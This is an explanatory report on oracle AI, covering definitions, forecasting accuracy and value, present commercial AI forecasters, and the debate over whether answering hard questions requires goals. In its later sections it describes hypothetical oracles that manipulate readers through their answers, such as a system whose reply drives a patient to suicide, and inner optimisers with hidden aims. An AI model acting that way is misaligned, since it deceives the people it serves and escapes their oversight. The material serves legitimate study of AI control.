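# Oracle AI and the limits of forecasting

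## What an oracle AI is, and what counts as a forecast

An oracle AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence, possibly far more capable than any person, that does nothing except answer questions. Researchers who worry about losing control of very capable machines have argued over the idea since at least 2008. It appeals to people because the machine would supply knowledge while humans kept making the decisions. Its value would depend partly on whether it continued to only answer questions, and partly on how much there is for it to know. Many of the questions people would most like to ask it are about the future, and nobody has shown that any system, however capable, could answer those well.

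The usual definition comes from a paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an oracle AI as one "that does not act in the world except by answering questions". This restricts the way out of the system and leaves its inside open. An oracle might be an elaborate calculating device with no aims. It might also be an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions for the results they bring about, whose only available actions happen to be answers. (Whether anything could answer hard questions without having goals is a long-running dispute.)

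Read literally, the definition excludes every computer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had already argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that thinking is a physical process. Electrons move through transistors, and a spinning hard drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull on things outside the room, which chaotic physics can amplify into large effects. So the workable reading is that the system's conclusions reach the outside world only through its answers, and that heat and vibration don't count. Yudkowsky objected that "doesn't count" is a human judgement and very hard to write into a machine's goals. That is a serious problem for someone building an oracle, but a much smaller one for someone deciding whether a system is an oracle.

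The name "oracle AI" probably comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the three who wrote the 2012 paper, though the evidence is thin. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the forum that hosted much of the early discussion, credits him with the name. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Oracle AI* says he "apparently" suggested the idea first. Neither entry points to a text in which he did so. The name was in use by 2008, when Yudkowsky wrote that people kept reinventing the oracle proposal, and a comment under his post mentions that Bostrom thought the concept might be important.

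The word "oracle" also has an older meaning in computability theory, where it refers to a black box that instantly computes some function, possibly one that no computer could compute. An oracle AI is a machine with finite time, memory and data, and it can be wrong. A reader's comment on the *Oracle* entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, objects that the two meanings clash.

### Genies, sovereigns and tools

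Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the oracle with three other designs, which he calls castes. Grace (2014) summarises them in *Superintelligence 15*, written for an online reading group on the book. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly to pursue long-term goals. A tool differs from the others mainly because it isn't goal-directed.

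Suppose that a city's health office wants fewer flu deaths next winter. If it uses an oracle, it has to ask a question, such as which vaccination plan would save the most lives. The oracle answers in text, and nothing happens in the city until somebody reads the answer and acts on it. A genie would treat the office's wish as an order. It would buy the vaccine, hire the nurses, book the halls, and then stop. A sovereign would have a standing instruction to look after the city's health, so it wouldn't need a request. It might have started in spring, or it might have concluded that dirty air kills more people than flu and spent the money on that instead. If the office uses a tool, a planner enters a vaccination schedule into a simulation program, reads the resulting curve, and tries another schedule. The planner searches for a good plan, while the software simulates each schedule without pursuing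 a goal of its own.

The boundaries between oracles, genies and sovereigns are not sharp. A genie ordered only to explain is an oracle for as long as the order lasts, and an oracle whose plans the health office follows line by line has much the same effect as a genie. Grace reports Bostrom's view that each type could more or less emulate the others, so they don't differ in what they could ultimately achieve. A genie or a sovereign could even have a preview function that describes what it is about to do. The difference lies in the human step between the machine's conclusion and its effect. Bostrom thinks this step is worth keeping. He suggests that anyone who plans to lock a genie in a strong physical container might do better to build it without the means to act physically and ask it for blueprints.

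Oracles and tools are harder to separate. "Oracle" describes a system's output and "tool" describes its lack of goals, so a single system can be both. Grace tried to plot the castes by how goal-directed a system is and how much control people keep over it. Oracles came out as a kind of tool or, if they are tightly constrained agents, a kind of genie. Arbital simply classifies them as genies. The classification matters less than the fact that a system can meet the definition of an oracle and still have goals.

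### Advisors, question-answerers and predictors

Oracles can be divided more finely by the kind of question they answer. *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* (Muehlhauser, 2012), which draws on an old draft by Daniel Dewey, first separates out the oracles that are goal-seeking agents, then sorts the rest, which are meant to be "very smart calculators", into three kinds. A predictor takes a body of data and returns a probability distribution over future data; for the health office, the future data might be weekly hospital admissions until March. A question-answerer takes a body of data and a question and returns an answer. An advisor takes a body of data and works out what its users ought to do.

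An advisor has to do much more than a predictor. To tell the city what to do about flu, a system must weigh deaths against closed schools, sore arms and other uses of the money. Muehlhauser argues that this requires a complete formal statement of human values, or a formal method for finding them. If he is right, a safe advisor is as hard to build as an AI that people could trust to act alone.

Muehlhauser extends the worry to question-answerers, since a user can type the advisor's question into one. He argues that if the system can't answer it, the actions it recommends elsewhere will probably be unsafe too, because what counts as safe depends on human values. This seems hasty, since people already consult search engines and reference books that contain no theory of what is good for them, and they judge the answers themselves. This objection is weaker when the answer is a design that no recipient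 can fully inspect.

Predictors seem the most harmless of the three because they only make numerical predictions about data. Muehlhauser thinks very powerful predictors are also unsafe, because a forecast that people read can change the events it describes. Apart from that problem, predictors have a clear advantage in that anyone can eventually compare their forecasts with what happened.

Oracles also differ in breadth. Bostrom counts a pocket calculator as a superhuman oracle for a very narrow domain. Arbital lists a more ambitious example, a system that would report whether a theorem has a proof in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics. The entry says that people might be able to build such a system safely, but that nobody can see how to use it to save the world. A general oracle, which would take any question in ordinary language on any subject, would be much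 harder to build. Bostrom thinks anyone who could build a good one could probably also build a generally capable AI. A general oracle would only answer questions, but it would need most of the same abilities, so it is not a modest first step towards advanced AI.

### Testing the definition on existing systems

A calculator counts as an oracle because it only displays digits. Its arithmetic is superhuman, but nobody is afraid of it. Being an oracle evidently doesn't indicate that a system is dangerous or important.

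Whether a system is an oracle depends on what people attach to it as well as on its code. A weather model, for example, starts from today's measurements and steps the equations of the atmosphere forward in time. It produces the same kinds of map every few hours without anyone typing in a question, which makes it a predictor in Muehlhauser's sense, and it counts as an oracle if one treats the schedule as a standing question. If engineers connect its output to a flood barrier that closes automatically whenever the model predicts a surge above three metres, the combined system acts on the world, even though the model's code hasn't changed.

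A chatbot that takes in text and returns text also fits the definition, and it is the first of these examples that is arguably general. It fits uneasily, though, because much of what people type into chatbots isn't a question. They ask for letters, plans and computer programs, and a user who runs a program without reading it gives the chatbot a way to act that it otherwise lacks. The definition also doesn't require accuracy, so even a chatbot that makes things up counts as an oracle, though a bad one.

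The same chatbot with web search is, strictly speaking, not an oracle, because it must send requests to other people's computers before it answers. These requests usually leave only a line in a server's log, but they can carry information out, and on a badly built website fetching a page can change something. A system that searched a stored copy of the web instead would meet the definition, but its news would be out of date. The language models that people use as forecasters usually have search, so they are oracles only in a loose sense. This matters for an argument that oracles are safe, but it hardly affects a measurement of how well a system predicts.

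### From true answers to forecasts

The definition doesn't require an oracle's answers to be useful, and even a true answer may not be. If someone asks who will win an election, an oracle could respond with a complete and correct list of the positions of atoms afterwards. The list might contain the result, since it would include the ink on the tally sheets, but no questioner could work out the winner from it. A useful oracle therefore needs to give answers that are correct and that tell questioners what they wanted to find out, which one might call informative accuracy.

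That second half is hard to define precisely, because an answer informs a particular person with a particular purpose, and the wording of a question doesn't include what the questioner was trying to find out. Yudkowsky had raised a similar objection to proposals for an AI that answers questions the way its programmers meant them. He argued that "the way the programmers meant them" is not a natural category that a machine would find ready-made in the world.

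Asking for a probability reduces ambiguity, because the answer to "How likely is it that candidate A wins?" is a number between 0 and 1 rather than a paragraph of prose. Most of the remaining ambiguity is in the question. For example, it may be unclear whether A wins if she gets the most votes but a court then annuls the count. The person asking has to settle this beforehand, along with who will decide whether A won.

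From here on, a forecast means a probability or a range of values, given in advance, for an outcome that people can later check. A question resolves when its answer is later settled as a matter of fact. "Will it be a bad winter for flu?" can't resolve, because two honest people could disagree about it forever. "Will the health office's report of 1 May record more than 200 flu deaths?" resolves on 1 May according to the report's count, even if that count is wrong. The horizon is the time between a forecast and the event it concerns, so an answer given on 1 November has a horizon of six months.

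One resolved question reveals very little about a forecaster. If someone gives 70% and the event fails to happen, the forecast may still have been the best available, since events with a 70% chance fail three times in ten. Over many questions, though, one can check calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the events given 70%, about 70% should happen. (For ranges the idea is the same, and a forecaster's 80% ranges should contain the true value about 80% of the time.)

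Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic.

### The Brier score

The measure that most of the later evidence relies on is the Brier score. Write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, take the difference between that and the stated probability, square it, and average over all the questions. Lower is better. A forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and anyone can get exactly 0.25 by answering 50% to everything. (Some publications add up the squares for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles all these figures.)

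Take an event whose true chance is 70%. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if it happens, because 0.2 squared is 0.04, and 0.64 if it doesn't. The expected score is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.220. A forecaster who says 70% can expect 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.210, which is slightly better. In general, with true chance p and stated probability q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

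The second term on the right is the penalty for saying something other than the true chance. It vanishes only when q equals p, and it is the same size for overstating as for understating:

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score when the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 |
| 60% | 0.220 |
| 70% | 0.210 |
| 80% | 0.220 |
| 90% | 0.250 |
| 100% | 0.300 |

A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. Scoring the plain difference instead of its square loses this property. In the same example, where lower is better, an honest 70% would have an expected score of 0.42, while a flat 100% would get 0.30, so anyone rewarded by that rule would learn to exaggerate. The property also depends on the forecast having no effect on the outcome, which may not hold for an oracle whose answers people act on.

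The gap between 0.210 and 0.220 is small enough for luck to hide. On any single question of this type, the person who says 80% has a 70% chance of getting the better score, because the event happens 70% of the time. It takes about 340 independent questions for the 70% forecaster's expected advantage to reach twice its standard error. Comparing good forecasters therefore requires many questions, and more still if the outcomes share a cause, such as thirty elections in one year all swayed by the same recession, because each then provides less independent evidence.

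The first term, p(1 − p), is the 0.210 that remains even when the forecaster has done everything right, because no choice of q removes it. It is irreducible only given the information that produced the 70%.

In the rainy town, the forecaster who says 30% every morning has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210. A rival with satellite pictures sorts the 100 days into 40 with a 60% chance of rain and 60 with a 10% chance. That still makes 30 days of rain, and the rival is also perfectly calibrated, but the expected score falls to 0.4 × 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.150. More than a quarter of the first forecaster's seemingly irreducible score was due to missing information.

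Irreducible uncertainty in the strict sense is the part of the error that would remain even with all the information and computation available in advance. You can't tell from a Brier score how large that part is. A forecaster stuck at 0.150 may have reached that minimum, or may be far above it for lack of one good instrument. This matters for oracle AI because even a system much more capable than people could improve on their score only by the difference between it and the minimum.

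For some questions, the lowest achievable error is zero. A person may reasonably put a 10% chance on the billionth digit of π being a 7, and that forecast can be given a Brier score, but the digit is already fixed and enough computation will move the probability to 0 or 1. Questions about existing facts, such as how many people live in Lagos tonight or who painted a certain picture, also have answers already, though the evidence may be scattered or lost. For questions about the future, it is at least possible that nothing available today settles the answer. The same subject can raise both kinds of question. For example, whether the Riemann hypothesis is true is a question of mathematics, while whether anyone will publish a proof before 2035 depends on people, funding and luck. An oracle might be superb at questions that already have answers and only moderately better than a well-informed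 person at questions about the future. The limits of forecasting concern questions about the future, so the rest of this report deals with those.

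## What an oracle would be used for

Most people who propose building an oracle expect it to help users make decisions. The broadest purpose is to get a very capable machine's knowledge without letting the machine act on it. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern thinks this plan will fail, but gives a fair example of it in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Researchers train a system on chemical structures, ask it which new compounds look like useful drugs, and leave doctors to run the trials and decide what to give patients. The question might be "Which of these 500 compounds is most likely to lower blood pressure?" and the decision is which ones to test. A wrong answer wastes a trial, but the trial should reveal the mistake before the drug reaches a pharmacy.

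An oracle could also give early warning, which governments already use AI for. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, suggests that leaders in a crisis could ask an AI forecaster whether a given strategy makes a world war more likely, or "Will China invade Taiwan this decade?" The answer about Taiwan would affect how many weapons to send and how many computer chips to stockpile. A more modest question is how many people in Somalia will be driven from their homes by drought, floods and fighting over the next three months, which an aid agency needs to know before it ships tents and food. In April 2026 the International Organisation for Migration, a UN body, published a forecast of 304,362, according to The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict*. Three weeks later one of the organisation's data scientists thought the figure might be only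 a few per cent off.

An oracle could also help people choose among policies or research projects. A ministry with money for one programme might ask by how much free school meals would raise attendance, and by how much free buses would. The best evidence would be a randomised trial of each, but ministries often have to choose before anyone has run one. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) makes the sensible point that in such cases an AI forecast doesn't have to match a trial. It only has to improve on the human guess that the ministry would otherwise use. (Questions about what would happen under each option are harder to check than questions about what will happen, because the ministry only ever sees the result of the option it picks.)

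AI safety researchers most want an oracle to help them design safer AI. A laboratory might ask "Will an agent trained in this way resist being switched off?" and decide from the answer whether to train it. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) describes this hope, and Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, a system meant to explain the world without pursuing goals, is partly intended for this use. Holden Karnofsky, in a passage that Gwern quotes, suggested that a sufficiently helpful tool could make all earlier work on the theory of friendly AI moot. But a bad answer here is much harder to catch than a bad answer about blood pressure, since the obvious test is to build the agent and observe it. An oracle restricted to mathematics would be easier to check, because a simple program can verify a proof. The 2017 paper warns that even then, a larger AI system might exploit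 flaws in a narrow oracle to manipulate the person using it.

### When an answer is worth having

"Better predictions can lead to better actions", according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025). Often they don't, and a standard calculation in decision theory, the value of information, shows when they do. It is the difference between how well someone can expect to do with an answer and without one.

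Suppose a city's health office must decide on 1 November whether to rent an extra hospital ward for the winter. The rent is $2 million. If the flu season is severe, the city loses $8 million without the ward but pays only the rent with it. One winter in five is severe, so without a forecast the office puts the chance at 20%. Not renting then has an expected cost of 0.2 × $8 million = $1.6 million, which is less than the rent, so the office shouldn't rent. Renting is worthwhile only if the chance of a severe season rises above 2 ÷ 8, or 25%.

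Now the office consults a calibrated forecaster who puts the chance of a severe winter at 60% in one autumn out of five and 10% in the others, which still averages 20%. At 60%, the office rents, because the $2 million rent is less than the expected loss of $4.8 million. At 10%, it doesn't rent, and expects to lose $0.8 million. Its average cost is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = $1.04 million, so the forecaster is worth $560,000 a year. A forecaster who was always right would be worth $1.2 million a year, because the office would then pay rent only in the severe winters, and no oracle could be worth more than that for this decision.

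Suppose instead that the rent is $5 million. The threshold rises to 62.5%, and this forecaster never gives a probability above 60%. The office wouldn't rent after either answer, and it wouldn't have rented without a forecast, so the forecaster is worth nothing to it. The forecasts are still as good as before, with an expected Brier score of 0.12, against 0.16 for someone who answers 20% every year.

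| What the office knows | Expected cost if the rent is $2 million | Expected cost if the rent is $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Only the usual 20% chance | $1.60 million | $1.60 million |
| A calibrated forecast of 60% or 10% | $1.04 million | $1.60 million |
| Whether the season will be severe | $0.40 million | $1.00 million |

For any set of actions and possible answers, the value of an answer is

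min over actions of E[cost] − Σ P(answer) × min over actions of E[cost | answer]

The first term is the expected cost of the best action chosen without a forecast, and the second is the average cost when the office picks the best action after each answer. If the forecasts are calibrated, free and have no effect on the outcome, the difference is never negative, because the office could always ignore them. It is zero when the same action is best after every possible answer.

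Bad calibration can make the value of a forecast negative. In the example with the $2 million rent, if severe seasons follow only 15% of the autumns in which the forecaster gives a 60% chance of one, an office that trusts the forecaster rents in the wrong years. It pays an average of $1.76 million a year, $160,000 more than it would without the forecasts.

This makes accuracy a poor guide to usefulness unless buyers also know their own thresholds. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) applies similar reasoning to farmers. In some years the forecast chance of a flood is close to the usual chance, which farmers already know, so the forecast may be of limited value to them. The paper also suggests measuring value by counting the farmers who changed a decision because of the forecasts, which doesn't require knowing anyone's costs. That count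 is a lower bound on how many farmers benefit if the forecasts are well calibrated, incorporate what farmers already know, and concern decisions that matter.

### Who buys AI forecasts now

Several start-ups already sell forecasts made by language models, and hedge funds are their quickest customers. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of the start-up Preseen, told AFP that funds move fast when they think they can make money from something. The same AFP article, published in The Straits Times as *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, quotes Toby Shevlane of Mantic, a London company, who says that some of his customers use its forecasts when they trade. Mantic also gives a large American company likely scenarios for the regulation of its industry, and it has worked for the British government. According to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026),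 one of Mantic's investors told Reuters that some companies and government agencies had already integrated its AI, but Mantic declined to name its customers.

Nearly all of this comes from people with something to sell. The trading results are more concrete, but they are a selected sample, because small losses don't make the news. A September 2026 article in the Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. FutureSearch, a rival company, had gained 6% since June on a portfolio of $100,000. A count of changed decisions, as in the monsoon paper, would be better evidence that customers who aren't traders benefit from what they buy.

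The difference in price and speed is easier to establish. The usual alternative is a panel of superforecasters, people selected for their top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, whom AI systems now roughly match on some tests. A panel's forecast can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the same article, while FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. *Who are the Superforecasters?*, Good Judgment's account of its own panels, says they answer "within days", after the company's staff have helped the client word the question. FutureSearch's listed prices are lower still for large batches, at $9 for 116 numerical forecasts and $5 for 55 yes-or-no forecasts, or eight to nine cents each, though the price varies with the research a question needs.

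This hardly matters for the hospital ward, because a $10,000 panel saves $560,000 and the office can wait all autumn for it. Cheap forecasts make a difference for the much larger number of decisions where a better answer would save only a few hundred dollars, so nobody would convene a panel.

Governments mostly use other methods. ACLED, a non-profit that records political violence, runs a model called CAST, which predicts organised violence up to six months ahead. UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry use it. The UN Development Programme and the EU's diplomatic service have adopted VIEWS, a similar system run from Oslo. Both rely on patterns in data on past conflicts. Corrado Scognamillo of the UN Development Programme told The Economist that his team finds such models useful only where fighting is already under way, and that all of them seem unreliable at predicting new conflicts. In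 the United States, INFER gathers forecasts from crowds for the intelligence agencies and the Departments of Defense and State.

Newer systems are closer to an oracle. RAND, an American think tank, finished one in February 2026. At The Economist's request, the system estimated a 20% chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year. No human vetted that estimate, although people normally check both the inputs and the outputs when a government agency orders one.

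### From a probability to a decision

De Neufville (2026) suggests in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that using forecasts may turn out to be harder than making them. He is a forecaster and works with Preseen, so he has an interest in the answer. He argues that decision-makers rarely know what to do with the probability of one outcome on its own, and that they also need to know why it is likely, what would make it more or less likely, and how it compares with many alternatives.

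The ward example hides this difficulty because it supplies everything except the probability. There are two options with known costs, and renting a ward doesn't affect how much flu there is. A real health office might also vaccinate earlier, borrow beds from the next county or close schools for two weeks, and some of these would change the chance of a severe season. A single probability in November would leave out most of the information the office needs to choose among these options.

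*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly explains that decision-makers have underused forecasts in the past because the forecasts don't show how decisions affect outcomes. The proposed remedies are mostly administrative. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* recommends giving policymakers a simple formal way to request forecasts, and later reviewing how the forecasts influenced their decisions. RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) treats forecasting as an addition to intelligence analysts' existing work, not a replacement for it.

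De Neufville is hopeful that AI will help, since a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. An official who can ask fifty follow-up questions in a morning is in a much better position than one who receives a single probability from a panel. This seems right about the time saved, but it is less clear that the fifty answers would be good. Many of them would concern options that nobody will ever try, and a tournament record on ordinary questions is not a direct test of how well a model answers those.

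### Whether answers are enough

Some critics doubt that an oracle's answers, even correct ones, could change the outcomes that matter most. Arbital gives the example of an oracle that reports only whether a theorem has a proof, which results from trying to make an oracle safe by restricting it. An oracle that writes free-form advice might manipulate its readers, so its designers limit it to choosing between two policies. It could still choose the policy that suits its own ends, so they limit it further, to proving theorems that people picked beforehand. A simple program checks each proof and passes on only "proved" or "not proved". It's hard to see how that system could hurt anyone.

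It is also hard to see how an oracle that only proves theorems chosen by its designers would stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI, which is the problem these critics care about. Mathematicians would love to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, but no plan for making AI safe depends on it. In a young field, the hard part is usually working out which theorem is worth proving. If the designers let the oracle suggest theorems, or whole designs for an AI, they make it more useful but also restore its ability to mislead them.

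This is a good argument against relying on a heavily restricted oracle to protect the world from other AI systems. It doesn't show that such an oracle is useless, because most valuable inventions don't prevent catastrophes. Even a short answer can be valuable. The health office needs only a single yes or no in November, and a good answer is worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The oracle's usefulness depends on whether people can think of questions whose short answers would change important choices. Such questions are hard enough to find that Stuart Armstrong, the lead author of the 2012 paper, once offered prizes for good ones.

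### Power for the owner

An oracle that works as intended could still do harm through the people who own it, a concern Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom raised in their 2012 paper. An owner who could reliably foresee markets, elections and rivals' plans would have great power even if the machine never acted. Competition to control the first such oracle also rewards haste, because a developer who spends an extra year on testing risks losing to one who doesn't.

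Present systems show a mild version of this. Veselovsky expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon, leaving little profit for ordinary bettors. He also told AFP he was "a little bit scared" that Russia or China might have better systems. La Gazette France's *L'IA qui prédit l'avenir, de quoi attirer la finance, les entreprises*, a longer version of the AFP article, says these products will remain too expensive for private individuals, at least in the medium term. FutureSearch's price of nine cents a forecast suggests otherwise, although the cheapest forecasts may not beat the market.

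Governments can misuse forecasts too. Scognamillo points out that a prediction of unrest, right or wrong, will tempt some regimes to crack down before anything happens. The International Organisation for Migration published its Somalia forecast with reduced geographical detail, a choice The Economist links to the risk of drawing unwelcome attention to vulnerable people.

One reply is that this objection applies with more force to the alternatives. An oracle's owner still depends on people who can refuse to carry out the plan or leak it, while a dictator with a genie doesn't need them. Another reply is that wide access would help. Veselovsky says Preseen sells forecasts instead of running its own investment fund because the market of decision-makers is much larger than what a fund could earn. If that remains true of more capable systems, owners will have a commercial reason to share the answers.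 But it may well not, since a forecast that lets its owner beat everyone else loses much of its value once everyone else has it. Neither reply does much about haste, which comes from the race between developers. Reducing it would take rules or agreements among them, which an oracle's design doesn't provide.

### Slow advice and fast action

Competition also pushes people to remove the human step between answer and action. Gwern argues that people who wait for advice and then act on it will lose to people who let their systems act. If human review takes half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm could only double the overall speed. Similarly, if the health office gets a forecast in ten minutes instead of a week, but a committee still needs a week to discuss it, the whole process takes about one week instead of two, compared with ten minutes if there were no committee.

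The human might not improve the decisions. In "advanced chess", where players consult chess programs during the game, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. He expects users to lose the skill to check a machine's advice and eventually approve whatever it recommends.

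Steve Byrnes answers this objection in a 2019 LessWrong post, *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*. He doesn't deny that agents would be more effective, but he mainly argues that every safe design will be less effective than some unsafe one, because an agent that limits its own impact will also lose to one that doesn't. He concludes that societies will have to agree at some point not to build the most powerful systems, and that they may as well stop at oracles, which could already speed up technology and help people think more clearly.

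Byrnes also thinks that this agreement would be easier to keep than one that permitted capable agents. "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen" is a simple rule, and outside inspectors would have some chance of checking it. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with broadly human-level abilities or better.) A rule that allowed low-impact agents would lead to endless argument over what counts as low. A rogue employee could also probably make a well-behaved agent dangerous by deleting its restraints. Making an oracle dangerous would take more work, though Byrnes admits that this technical barrier might not be high.

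If an oracle is too weak, he suggests asking it how to build a better oracle or a safe agent. His last reply is that a plan only needs to last until better ideas make current thinking obsolete. He calls this answer a cop-out with "a kernel of truth".

All of this assumes that somebody has already built an oracle that gives honest and non-manipulative answers. Byrnes acknowledges this. He marked the post as low confidence and added a note in 2022 saying that it has some errors and no longer reflects his thinking. His argument about coordination is still the best of the five replies, because it applies to any design that is both safe and limited. The bright line looks weaker because, as one reader objected under the post, a person can technically remain in the loop without making much difference. AI forecasters with web search would also break the rule about pixels, and few customers would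 want a version that obeyed it.

The competition matters more when delay does more harm. A price forecast is of little use to a hedge fund that takes a week to consider it, but a health office loses nothing by thinking about a ward until mid-November. War is closer to trading. Ukraine's defence ministry is testing a platform called SPECTR with several combat units, according to Censor.NET's *Defence Ministry developing SPECTR AI platform* (2026). It is supposed to predict possible enemy moves and help soldiers choose a course of action. Soldiers still make the choice, but an army that was losing battles because it decided minutes too late would have a strong reason to let the platform choose instead. Oracles seem most likely to survive competition in large, slow decisions such as which vaccine to develop or where to build a dam.

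Gwern also argues that agents will give better answers as well as act faster, because the methods that teach a system to choose actions also teach it which data to study, how long to think and what to look up. A forecaster that can decide which web pages to read has an obvious advantage over one that gets a fixed folder of documents, and deciding what to read is already a small action. Byrnes's replies mostly don't address this argument.

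## Whether a system can answer hard questions without pursuing goals

Gwern's claim that agents give better answers is weaker than an older argument that an oracle without goals couldn't answer hard questions at all. Yudkowsky made that argument in *Dreams of Friendliness*, in response to people who kept telling him that an oracle would need no goals because it would "just answer questions". He compares this to a person who hears "What time is it?", looks at a watch and says "7:30". Answering doesn't feel like wanting anything, but the person bought the watch, learned to turn their head as a curious infant, and does it all with an elaborate brain that evolution produced. Yudkowsky thinks people imagine that question-answering can be separated from this machinery because they never notice the machinery in themselves.

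Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. Good answers to hard questions are extremely rare among possible answers, so finding them takes a powerful search.
2. The search can't try everything, so the system must choose what to compute and what to learn.
3. Choosing in this way is pursuing a goal, even if the goal is only to answer the question.
4. A powerful system is dangerous if it pursues a goal that differs from what people want, so an oracle brings back the problem its supporters hoped to avoid.

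One danger he describes is a naive oracle that fills the universe with tiny users asking tiny questions, because these are quick to answer and take little computation. He says that building an oracle that works as people picture it is "a big nontrivial Friendly AI problem", meaning that it needs much of the same theory as building an AI with good goals, but he doesn't claim that it is impossible.

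### How well the premises hold up

Good answers are rare. A chain of 100 amino acids, with 20 kinds to choose from at each position, can take 20¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10¹³⁰, and hardly any of them would cure a disease. But a system can find a rare answer without comparing candidates. A weather model calculates tomorrow's map by stepping its equations forward, without generating other maps to choose from. The search happened earlier, when physicists looked for the equations. In a language model, much of the search happens during training, when an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. So a powerful search has to occur at some point in a system's history, but perhaps not while it is answering.

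This reply is weaker for questions that no known method can answer. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) uses the example of Rubik's Cube. By his account, researchers needed 15 years to prove that some position takes at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in at most 20. An oracle that improved on this would have to do original computer science to answer the question. That seems right for designs and proofs, but less clearly so for forecasts, which often combine familiar kinds of evidence.

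The premise about choosing covers both choosing what to compute and choosing what to learn, which carry very different risks. A route planner can't check every path across a country, so it uses a rule of thumb to explore the promising junctions first. This choice changes nothing outside the computer. Choosing what to learn can mean sending a request to somebody's server, commissioning a survey or running an experiment, all of which are actions in the world. An oracle has to choose what to compute, but its builders can keep it from choosing what to learn by fixing its data beforehand, if they are willing to give up the extra accuracy.

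Whether such choices amount to pursuing a goal depends on what the system ranks. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess engine, for example, prefers winning to losing. An image classifier trained to fit its probabilities to the examples has no such preference, but it acquires one if its programmers artificially give one category double weight.

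Yudkowsky anticipated a dispute about the word "goal" and thought it didn't matter, because the optimisation has to be there whatever anyone calls it. But what the optimisation is aimed at does matter. Two planners might search equally hard while only one favours plans that interfere with the world. Suppose a bridge is closed. A planner that ranks routes on a map takes the closure as fixed and sends the driver round it. A planner that ranked states of the world by how early the driver arrives would score a plan higher if it got the bridge reopened or kept other cars off the road.

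The danger in the last premise therefore requires more than powerful search. The system must also have preferences that extend beyond the answer and some ability to act on them. The argument still has some force because nobody writes a neural network's preferences by hand. Training keeps whatever scores well, and this could include an internal planner with its own aims, which researchers call an inner optimiser. Bostrom defines a tool as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour", but a system can easily behave in ways that nobody designed. He also worries that a strong enough search would behave much like an agent. The argument doesn't prove that goal-free oracles are impossible, but it does mean that builders must show they have made one.

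### Karnofsky's tool

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that builders could mostly keep a question-answering system from pursuing goals by separating calculation from action. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his complaint that Yudkowsky's research group had neglected the difference between tools and agents. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes much better than he does. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and it has no goal that would be served by tricking him into taking it.

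He had sketched a general version as a short program in an earlier conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The program works out what the user wants, then predicts and scores the outcome of every possible action. Its last line reports the highest-scoring action to the user. An agent could run the same program with a last line that carries out the action instead.

Yudkowsky replied that this sketch leaves the hard parts unexplained. It assumes working methods for understanding what the user wants and for predicting what any action would do. The program can't in practice go through every possible action, so it also needs a way to find good ones, which the sketch doesn't specify. The reporting step is also harder than it looks. If an oracle says a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check even that the protein will fold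 into the predicted shape. They could insist on plans they understand, but then the program has to choose explanations based on how they affect a human mind.

A commenter called Viliam_Bur gave an example of how that could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will certainly die soon, the patient despairs and commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. The prediction was accurate and, by the program's criteria, the request was met.

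This is a serious flaw in programs that score what they tell people by what happens afterwards, but a tool doesn't have to work like that. A program for the city's health office could score each vaccination plan by how many deaths there would be if the office carried it out, and then print the best plan in a fixed format. Or it could score each possible message by how many deaths there would be after the office read it. Exaggerating can improve the second program's score if a frightened office vaccinates faster. The first program's score doesn't depend on how the office reacts, so it will print the best plan even if the plan sounds so unpleasant that the office is sure to reject it. That plan could still have a terrible side effect that the score left out, but the program wouldn't have chosen the wording to hide it.

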